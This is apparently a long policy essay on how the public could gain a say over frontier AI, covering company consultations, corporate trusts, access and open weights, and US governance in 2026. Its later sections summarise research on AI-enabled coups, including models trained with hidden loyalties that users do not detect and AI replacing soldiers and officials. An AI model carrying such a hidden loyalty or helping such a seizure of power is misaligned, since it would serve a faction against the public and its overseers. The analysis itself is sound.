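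A survey company recruited a sample that matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers then admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so this rule probably excluded a large part of the public.

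Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and required people to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, which left 275.

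To choose among these, the organizers looked for agreement between people who otherwise disagreed. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

consensus score = estimated share of group A that agrees × estimated share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72, just below 0.723, the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution. The organizers arrived at this threshold by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

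*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the exercise as a step towards more participatory AI but calls it "a kind of rule by the majority". However, the scoring rule protects minorities quite well. Polis divided participants into groups of 708 and 386. If everyone in the larger group and only 30% of the smaller one had agreed with a statement, about 75% of all participants would have supported it, but it would have scored just 0.3.

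However, this rule leaves contested questions unanswered. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement won over both groups, so the constitution included neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to make any trade-offs between the remaining principles.

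The organizers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then used its usual method, Constitutional AI, to train a small model on these principles. For each prompt in a database, a grading model compares two responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to give responses that the second model scores highly. Anthropic trained another model the same way on its own constitution, so any difference between the two had to come from the principles.

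About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and was more likely to say what the AI should do than what it shouldn't.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
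| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| "Was the moon landing faked?" | Explained the evidence that it was real | Refused to answer |

People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Using the public's principles therefore reduced quality little, if at all, at least for a small model in 2023. This weakens any claim that public input must make AI worse.

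It is less clear how much the public's principles determined the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow any specific principle. Training settings that participants never saw also had a large effect. *Collective Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic, reports that early versions of both models answered the greeting "hey" by apologizing for their "inappropriate and harmful" previous responses. The engineers fixed this by giving less weight to harmlessness in training, without changing either model's constitution.

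The model trained on the public constitution was only for research, but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the constitution's clauses to train a model it released.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. In 2025 the Collective Alignment team recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, a third of them living in the United States, so that it could compare their views with the document. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself.

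OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate their support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI mentions that this training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain part of the agreement.

Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. A researcher and an AI system each drafted changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. They weighed what participants wanted against the company's safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way.

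OpenAI adopted some of the changes. One clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed another change they wanted, which would let models write erotica for consenting adults.

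The refusal was probably sensible, because somebody who ranks four answers to one user's request has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign made the same request ten million times. But OpenAI could have put that objection to the participants and asked them again. It would then have known whether the refusal had public support or overruled an informed opinion. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, and it listed this among the study's limitations.

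In January 2026 the team turned the same participants' comments into a public dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists what people wanted a model to do or avoid in 986 situations. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include the Islamic context. The full version of the dataset keeps such conflicts, while a short version has up to four compatible criteria for each prompt and leans towards the dominant views. Researchers can use either version to measure how far a model's answers differ from what participants wanted, but OpenAI doesn't have to make the answers match. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

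### Meta's forums and Anthropic's hard questions

Meta runs its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. These are deliberative polls, in which people learn about the issues and discuss them before they answer. The first forum on generative AI, in 2023, brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should behave.

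Meta's forums are meant to be representative of the public, but Ovadya and colleagues note that they only inform the company's policies and products. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though the board can only advise on general policies. The company could give a forum much more power by making its conclusions binding, as the board's rulings on posts are.

Anthropic's newest initiative is broader and looser. In *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026), the company asked people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it takes in response. It had already held dozens of focus groups, surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and commissioned the Public Record survey. The initiative's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, presents questions that the company collected on a trip around the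 United States.

This approach has the advantage of letting people raise whatever they like. The first example in Anthropic's announcement is "Who decides the rules for AI?", a question neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked participants in its earlier exercises. But the people who send in questions choose themselves, so they don't represent the public, and they have no vote on which questions matter most or on what Anthropic should do about them. Anthropic's promise to report its actions is more valuable than its invitation to send questions, provided that it also reports which requests it turned down.

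### What nobody asked

The Democracy Levels measure how much of a decision a company has handed over. None of these exercises rates above L1, where the public informs a decision that the company makes. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably belongs there too. The other levels given below follow from their definitions.

| Exercise | Level | Why |
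|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | L0 | The teams developed methods, and OpenAI had no particular decision for them to inform |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | L1 | Participants voted on principles, and Anthropic decided how to use them |
| Meta's Community Forums | L1 | Participants deliberated, and Meta decided what to do with their conclusions |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | L1 | Participants ranked answers, and OpenAI inferred changes and approved or rejected them |
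| Anthropic's hard questions, 2026 | L0 | Anyone could send a question, but no process gave the senders an equal say |

The exercises that reached L1 were all about values and limits, mainly how a chatbot should talk. None covered whether to build AGI, how fast to improve AI, when to release a model, who may use it or who should get the gains. Participants sometimes tried to raise these subjects. In Collective Constitutional AI, one participant proposed restricting access to AI for people with a criminal record. The moderators removed the statement because they were looking for values that a chatbot could follow. This made sense for the project, since training a model on a constitution can't determine who gets an account, but it meant that participants couldn't vote on the idea.

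OpenAI also limited what public input could change in the Model Spec. The document ranks OpenAI's platform rules above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of this ranking, so the public had the least influence over the rules that nobody else can override.

### Is this just market research?

Obsolete argues that the companies' exercises are little more than "dressed up 'market research'". Companies decide whether and how to use what people tell them, and they ask how people would adjust the technology without asking whether it should exist. The Odyssean Institute also compares OpenAI's grants to market research, and adds that the experiments had no connection to the company's decisions about what to release.

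Asking the public for its views doesn't give it control over an AI developer, just as asking drivers which color they prefer doesn't give them control over a car company. A developer that chooses the question and may ignore the answer will tend to ask when it doesn't mind what people say.

In other respects the exercises differ from market research, which firms usually keep private. Anthropic and OpenAI published their data and described their mistakes. Anthropic admitted that it had probably been wrong to train both models on the same set of prompts, since some of the public's principles didn't apply to those prompts. OpenAI disclosed which popular proposals it had rejected. Disclosure is useful because it lets critics argue with a decision, but they still can't reverse it.

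The best defense of these exercises is that they test methods that binding bodies could use later. Binding a company to a faulty process is risky, so the faults are best found while the stakes are low. Organizers found many, including that people write confused rules unless they see examples, that filtering for consensus removes the hardest questions, and that people who judge one answer at a time overlook effects on society.

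They also showed that a company can be bound by a rule that its model doesn't follow. A legislature or citizens' assembly could order a developer to train its AI to be "as unbiased and objective as possible", as the public's constitution did, but the order would mean little until someone could test whether the AI complied. More specific rules would probably be easier to test. They may also work better, since research cited in *C3AI* found that specific principles steer the details of a model's behavior better than general ones. An assembly that governs AI behavior should therefore spend less time on values that hardly anyone opposes, such as friendliness, and more on particular hard cases.

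This defense gets weaker over time. A company that runs a pilot should eventually decide whether to adopt what it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have each run further exercises since 2023, and neither has given participants more power than Collective Constitutional AI did. Reaching a higher level wouldn't require much new technology. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could have reached L2 by announcing beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements, and L3 by also committing to adopt the result. OpenAI could likewise have said in advance that it would reject only proposals that were illegal, infeasible or dangerous to other people. It might still have refused to allow targeted political content, but participants would have known the grounds for refusal.

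In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Obsolete, Amodei suggested that Claude's constitution could involve "systems of representative government having input". He added that he wouldn't do it today, because legislatures are so slow.

Legislatures are poorly suited to revising a document that Anthropic may want to change several times a year, but Anthropic could still involve the public by convening a panel like the one from 2023 whenever it plans a major revision. Even if Amodei's idea were carried out, "input" would again amount to L1, with a parliament in place of 1,000 volunteers.

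### Do trusts and foundations answer to the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to their corporate structure. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Each also has a separate body that is supposed to protect that purpose. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has provided "impartial oversight" of how well it pursues its public benefit mission.

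Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects part of the company's board. Anthropic chose the first trustees when it set up the Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.

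These bodies may well restrain the companies. A trustee with no shares can vote against a profitable launch more easily than an investor can, and can consider consequences decades away. The public might welcome that independence even when the trustee's decision is unpopular. Democracies give judges and central bankers similar independence for similar reasons.

Legislatures create courts and central banks, define their purposes, and usually help choose who runs them. The public has had no such role in Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation. In Lazar's terms, a trust may have a good purpose and use its power well, but people could still object that nobody had authorized the trustees to act for them. Trustees can also be impartial without being answerable, because they can weigh everyone's interests fairly even if nobody can remove them.

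The public can't sue Anthropic or OpenAI for neglecting humanity's interests the way beneficiaries of an ordinary private trust can sue its trustees. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit.

OpenAI's Foundation is slightly more answerable because it is a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities, and voters in Delaware and California elect theirs. An attorney general could step in if the Foundation abandoned its charitable purpose, but not just because the public disagreed with a decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Voters in other states and countries don't have even this indirect influence.

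It is also uncertain how well these structures will hold up under financial pressure. In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project calls Anthropic's Trust "a promising early step" but considers it unproven, especially against shareholder opposition, and cites Etsy, which gave up its public-benefit plans under investor pressure. Stronger options include a golden share, which would let an outside organization block specific violations of the company's mission, and a permanent controlling trust like Patagonia's. These would make it harder for a company to drift from its mission, but they would not give the public more say over what that mission is or requires.

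Giving employees more power would involve more people in decisions but wouldn't necessarily represent the public. The biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the normal voting rights, so they could eventually control its board. Employees of an AI company know more than almost anyone about what it is building, but many of them stand to become rich from it.

The guide's most democratic proposal is a council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership and a seat on the company's board. The council's director could easily be outvoted but, unlike the participants in any of the companies' exercises, would take part in decisions about what to build and when to release it. Anthropic's Trust already selects part of the board, so it could give such a council one of those seats without changing who owns the company.

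## Does giving everyone access to AI spread power or concentrate it?

None of the developers' consultations or trusts lets the public control frontier AI, but people could still gain power by using AI themselves. OpenAI relies heavily on this idea in its plan to give as many people as possible access to general AI.

### The case for access

Many people lose out because they can't afford expert help. A tenant who gets an eviction notice may have a week to respond to a landlord who has a lawyer. With capable AI, the tenant can spend that same evening finding out which defenses apply, drafting a reply and preparing for the hearing. Altman expects AI to add far more to what people can do than steam engines or electricity did. He also thinks people with easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power will find valuable uses for it themselves. That is plausible, because nurses and farmers know about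 problems that people at AI companies don't.

Access also helps people check large organizations, which can hide a lot in documents too long for anyone to read. A newspaper with three reporters could use AI to search 40,000 pages of council contracts for unusual payments. Villagers could use it to get a second opinion on a mining company's environmental study. The council and the mining company will use AI anyway, so keeping it from the reporters and villagers would only leave them further behind.

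Another argument for giving everyone access to AI is that adults should be free to ask AI about a diagnosis, a religion or a corrupt minister without needing permission from a company, an official or a majority of voters. This argument doesn't depend on people using AI well.

Altman combined the arguments from benefit and freedom in October 2026, when he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks* reports that he would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse if it meant giving up broad access, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI. He called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for a single San Francisco lab to keep the technology and dole out the benefits. But Stanciuc (2026),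 in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he ruled out accepting the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

Much of this is common sense. Societies accept road deaths in return for cars, and some fraud in return for telephones. But legislatures decided how much danger on the roads to accept when they set speed limits and required licenses and insurance. Altman doesn't explain how the world would agree to what he says it should accept. The single-lab alternative he describes is also extreme. Anthropic, the rival he was contrasting with OpenAI, sells its models to the public too, and its spokesperson told Politico that the rules it proposes would cover only frontier models. The practical disagreement is about which systems to release, to whom and when.

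### A service that somebody else can switch off

Access to AI can end quickly. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. Anthropic cut everyone off to be sure of complying.

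Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). About 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. Once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, it began restoring access for other customers on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

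This episode suggests that access to AI and democracy are separate aims that can conflict. An elected government overruled a developer, which no public consultation has ever done, and this immediately reduced the number of people who could use AI. The order targeted foreign nationals, who make up about 96% of the world's population and had no vote in electing the government that issued it.

Companies also limit access in less dramatic ways. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, and OpenAI's monitoring may pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. These are reasonable precautions for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but they also show that people use the service on terms the provider can change. If people had a right to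 AI, someone other than the provider would decide when their access could be cut off, and they could appeal.

Competition protects users somewhat, since a customer who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to another company's model. But switching is harder for a hospital that has built its records system around one model, and all American developers are subject to the same government. A company that could disrupt thousands of hospitals by withdrawing a product has power over them, even if it never uses that power. Broad access can therefore concentrate power if most people get it from the same few suppliers.

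### Who gets the strongest systems?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", but OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

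OpenAI did much the same in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained to find and fix security flaws. Early users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Vetting tends to favor large, established organizations because they have security teams to vet. OpenAI is trying to correct for this with a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services that are short of money. Some security researchers still complain that the limits leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

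Google released Gemini 4 Argon in a similar way. When it announced the model on September 30, only organizations it had vetted could use it, and they could not share or resell their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). On October 13, Google published a web page titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). But people on Gemini's free plan still couldn't use it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). In the Gemini app, "everyone" meant Pro and Ultra subscribers (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*).

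These delays were short. Paying customers waited 13 days for Argon, and Axios reported that OpenAI planned to open Astra to its paying customers within days of releasing it to a limited set of organizations. A short head start for defenders seems sensible, because they can fix some flaws before attackers get the same tool. It may be too short, since many organizations take months to install a security update.

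The gap between developers and everybody else matters more than the number of users, especially when progress speeds up, as it has at Anthropic. Suppose the public always gets a model four months after a developer's staff do. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay will leave the public as far behind in capability as eight months would have before. The developer's advantage over its users can therefore grow even as their number increases.

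Dickens sees the same weakness in any plan to give everyone superintelligence. Somebody has to build it first and then give it away, and they might decide not to. The first developer would be most tempted to keep it, because the system would be worth most while nobody else had one.

### The same model with different budgets

Two people can use the same model and get very different results if one of them can afford more computing power. Epoch AI keeps a set of 68 previously unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them at up to $300 a problem. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000.

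Trying every problem once at $300 would cost at most $20,400. The full set of attempts therefore cost at least ten times as much and produced two and a half times as many solutions. This is partly encouraging, because a fairly modest budget was enough for two of the five. But only the first proof of a theorem counts as a discovery, and the other three required a large budget. With so few solutions, the exact ratio is not reliable.

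Security work costs more. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux cost $1.2 million. A town's water company could buy access to the same model but could hardly afford a search on that scale. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $600 of AI a day, or roughly $150,000 in a working year.

Whether unequal budgets matter depends on what people use AI for. If two patients each want to understand a diagnosis, neither loses anything when the other spends more. But people also use AI against one another in court, lobbying and business. Suppose a tenants' group is in a dispute with its landlord, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the useful work done on the case. The tenants can spare 50 hours, and the landlord can pay for 500.

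| What AI changes | Tenants' useful hours | Landlord's useful hours | Tenants' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because neither side has it | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Each person's hour becomes worth ten | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Tenants buy 100 extra hours of AI work, and the landlord buys 10,000 | 150 | 10,500 | 1% |
| Each person's hour becomes worth ten, but work beyond 1,000 hours adds nothing | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

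The tenants have access to AI in all of the last three rows, but their chance of winning stays the same in one, falls almost to zero in another and more than triples in the third. Access narrows the gap when there is a limit to how much work is worth doing. A simple housing case probably has such a limit, because there are only so many relevant documents and arguments. A race to find software flaws or patent a drug may have no such limit, and a bigger budget could matter more in those contests than it does today.

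### Customers don't vote on the next system

Even a customer with the best model and plenty of computing power has no say in what the company trains next. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who dislike what an organization does can leave it, which he called "exit", or stay and try to change it, which he called "voice". Access to AI gives people exit, since they can cancel a subscription, but it doesn't give them voice, as voting would.

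A developer that loses enough customers over a model's dishonesty will try to make the next one more honest. But customers mostly leave over things they notice, such as price and quality, and seldom over how the company secures an unreleased model. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI also has far more influence than a student on the free plan, whereas each voter in an election counts once. People who don't use AI can't influence developers by leaving.

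Customers' money also helps pay for the next training run, even if they would have voted against it. Someone who needs AI to keep up at work may want the industry to slow down and still renew their subscription. So a company can't infer from having a billion users that they all support its plans. Altman avoids this mistake in his principles by asking for democratic decisions as well as access, but OpenAI has so far done much more about access.

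### Do open weights solve the problem?

Publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is a stronger form of access. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, for example to a language that no large company supports. The developer can't change their copy, watch what they do with it or take it back. A foreign business running a downloaded model in June 2026 would have been unaffected when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Outside researchers can also examine an open model much more closely than one they can only use through a website.

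Open models also put some pressure on the developers of closed ones, because a company that raises its prices or imposes unreasonable terms may lose customers to a free alternative. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. That lag matters little to somebody who wants help with a tax form, but it could decide a contest between a government and its opponents, or between a company that is automating its own research and a rival that isn't.

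Open weights do less to spread computing power. The largest models need expensive chips that few households or charities own, so most people would rent chips from a cloud company, which could also cut off their access. They could at least choose among several companies able to run the same model. New open models also depend on developers, who can stop publishing weights at any time and leave users with increasingly outdated copies.

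The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. If someone uses a closed model to plan an attack, the provider may notice, close the account and fix the weakness that let the request through. With an open model, users can train the safeguards away, and no provider is monitoring what they do with it.

Open models also limit what secrecy about closed models can achieve. If the four-month gap applies to cyber capabilities, an open model would match September's Astra in about January 2027, however tightly OpenAI restricted Astra. Restricting closed models therefore gains time, which defenders can use to repair their systems and legislators can use to decide whether anyone should publish a model with those abilities.

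### When one user can harm many people

Altman's claim that people will do far more good than bad with AI may well be true, but it doesn't settle who should have access to the most dangerous systems. Weighing the good uses against the bad ones is roughly the right approach for scams, because each scam hurts a limited number of people and the total harm grows with the number of scammers. But a single successful attack with an engineered disease could outweigh all the good uses.

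The share of users who are harmless is a poor guide to risk when a single bad one could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people use a model and 99.9999% of them are harmless. The other 100 would like to kill on a large scale. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding with the model's help, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only 1,000 people had access and malice were equally rare among them, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

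Defenses could change how risky broad access is. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings from its work with GPT-6 Cyber to the people who maintain the affected software, along with proposed fixes. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, so a short period of restricted access can make later access safer for everybody. Biological threats are harder to defend against because people's immune systems can't be updated like software. In April Altman called for countermeasures that would work against any pathogen. These would help, but they take much longer to build and distribute than a software update.

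Dickens doubts that releasing AI gradually solves this problem. If attacking is easier than defending, a criminal with a personal superintelligence could do catastrophic damage even if everyone else had one too. He also worries that many powerful AI systems with different goals might fight wars or carry out threats against one another. A balance of power protects people only if those who hold power can mostly deter or stop one another.

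The argument from freedom is also weaker here, because people's freedom to risk their own lives does not extend to releasing a dangerous pathogen that puts others at risk. Everyone exposed to that risk should have a say in how much of it to accept, so the decision needs to be a public one.

Officials and companies have begun to settle such questions between themselves. The US government tests new models for problems, and OpenAI made many changes to its own model during talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman thought the testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". But he didn't explain what the changes were, and the public can't easily understand the process if only the participants know what changed.

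### How power could concentrate even if everyone has AI

Most workers have some power over their employers because the employers need them. Suppose a translator's work is worth $60,000 a year to an agency. She can bargain for a wage below that, and she and her colleagues can threaten to strike. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the agency has little reason to pay her more than that. She may have access to the same AI, but that doesn't restore her bargaining power, because the agency can buy it directly. Access would still help her if she could use it to start a business or learn a job that people do better than machines, but AGI by definition leaves few such jobs. The profits would go mainly to whoever owned the AI and the computing power and already had the customers.

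Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them.
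3. An institution that keeps people in their roles anyway tends to lose ground to competitors that replace them.
4. Changes in one area speed up changes in others, for example when companies that have replaced their workers use the profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

This can happen without anyone wanting it, and each replacement may look reasonable to the people who make it. Even if everyone had a good AI assistant, companies, parties and armies could still stop needing people's cooperation. Countries that live off oil are a partial comparison, because a government can more easily ignore its citizens when it doesn't depend on their taxes.

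People might keep their power without being economically useful as long as elections still work. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet elected governments treat them well because they vote, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections work partly because soldiers, officials and workers would refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored the result. Once machines did those jobs, the vote would lose that protection. The disagreement is about how well laws and customs hold up when the people they protect can no longer bring the country to a halt. There is little historical evidence on this, because no society has ever been able to do without most of its people.

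Power could also concentrate much faster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state without the many helpers a would-be dictator needs today. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to them personally. Someone who controls an AI's training could give it a loyalty that later users don't detect. Or a few people could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

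Giving every citizen a chatbot does little about the danger of an army of obedient machines, because good advice would not enable unarmed citizens to resist one. It could make the danger of hidden loyalties worse. If ministries, broadcasters and the police all used the same popular model, whoever had planted a hidden loyalty in it would have a system secretly serving them inside each institution. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a widely used model, and independent inspectors might well catch an attempt. But the damage would grow with the number of institutions that relied on the model.

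Access works better as a safeguard against exclusive control. A small group could not easily outwit everyone else if courts, opposition parties, allied countries and rival companies had AI nearly as good as its own. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, which is different from giving everyone access. Fifty institutions with close to the best AI, enough computing power and some legal authority would probably do more to prevent a coup than a billion people using a free model.

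### When access helps democracy

Access to AI supports democratic governance when people can use it to find out what powerful organizations are doing and act on what they learn. For example, reporters who use AI to search a town council's contracts help the town govern itself if they can publish what they find and residents can vote the council out. The reporters also need to be able to keep using AI when their findings embarrass its provider or the government. Several competing suppliers, a good open model, and enough computing power to complete the search would make that more likely.

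Most uses of AI have no effect on who governs. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals or repair a bicycle is better off, which is reason enough to give them access, but neither they nor the company gains power over the other. The same is true when AI helps both sides of a dispute equally. A developer can fairly be proud of helping hundreds of millions of people in these ways, but that help doesn't make government more democratic.

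Access undermines democratic governance when so many people and public bodies depend on one developer that a legislature no longer dares to regulate it. Access also undermines it when a release exposes people to catastrophic risk before they or their representatives can object, particularly if nobody can recall the model. A more ordinary danger is that politicians will treat a large number of users as proof of public consent and see no need to ask the public.

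On present evidence, AI companies are spreading useful abilities very widely while keeping control of the strongest systems, most of the computing power and nearly all the decisions about what comes next. Most people are still better off with this access than with none. But OpenAI could double its users without giving up any of that control, and a legislature that delayed a dangerous model's release by a month would give the public more say even though it reduced access.

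## Which institutions could give the public a say over frontier AI?

Congress has not created an agency with the power to delay a dangerous model. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Congress was deadlocked on AI in autumn 2026, and the president preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves.

Austin argues that whatever structure fills this gap must be representative, transparent and accountable. Because AI changes so quickly, it must also be fast. An institution can therefore be judged by whether it represents the people affected, whether outsiders can see what it does and why, whether they can overrule or replace the people in charge, and whether it can act in time to affect the decision.

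### Who decides now in the United States

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the accord isn't only about systems far more capable than people.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports. The accord doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves.

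Top tech firms have signed a voluntary accord on AI standards. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump said, as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

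The companies that signed the AI accord met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks before the accord required any company to have an auditor.

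Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November the Justice Department created another task force to work with Clayton. The department's task force focuses mainly on foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and not on how developers build it.

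Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a member of Clayton's Force. His agency is investigating several of the companies the Force works with. Austin thinks this lets the administration approve the coordination it likes and threaten the rest with antitrust law. She recalls that Trump earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. So the government has power over the pace of development, but has used it to discourage the slowdown that most Americans tell pollsters they want.

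OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the plan stalled when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026). Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

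SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what the labs' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

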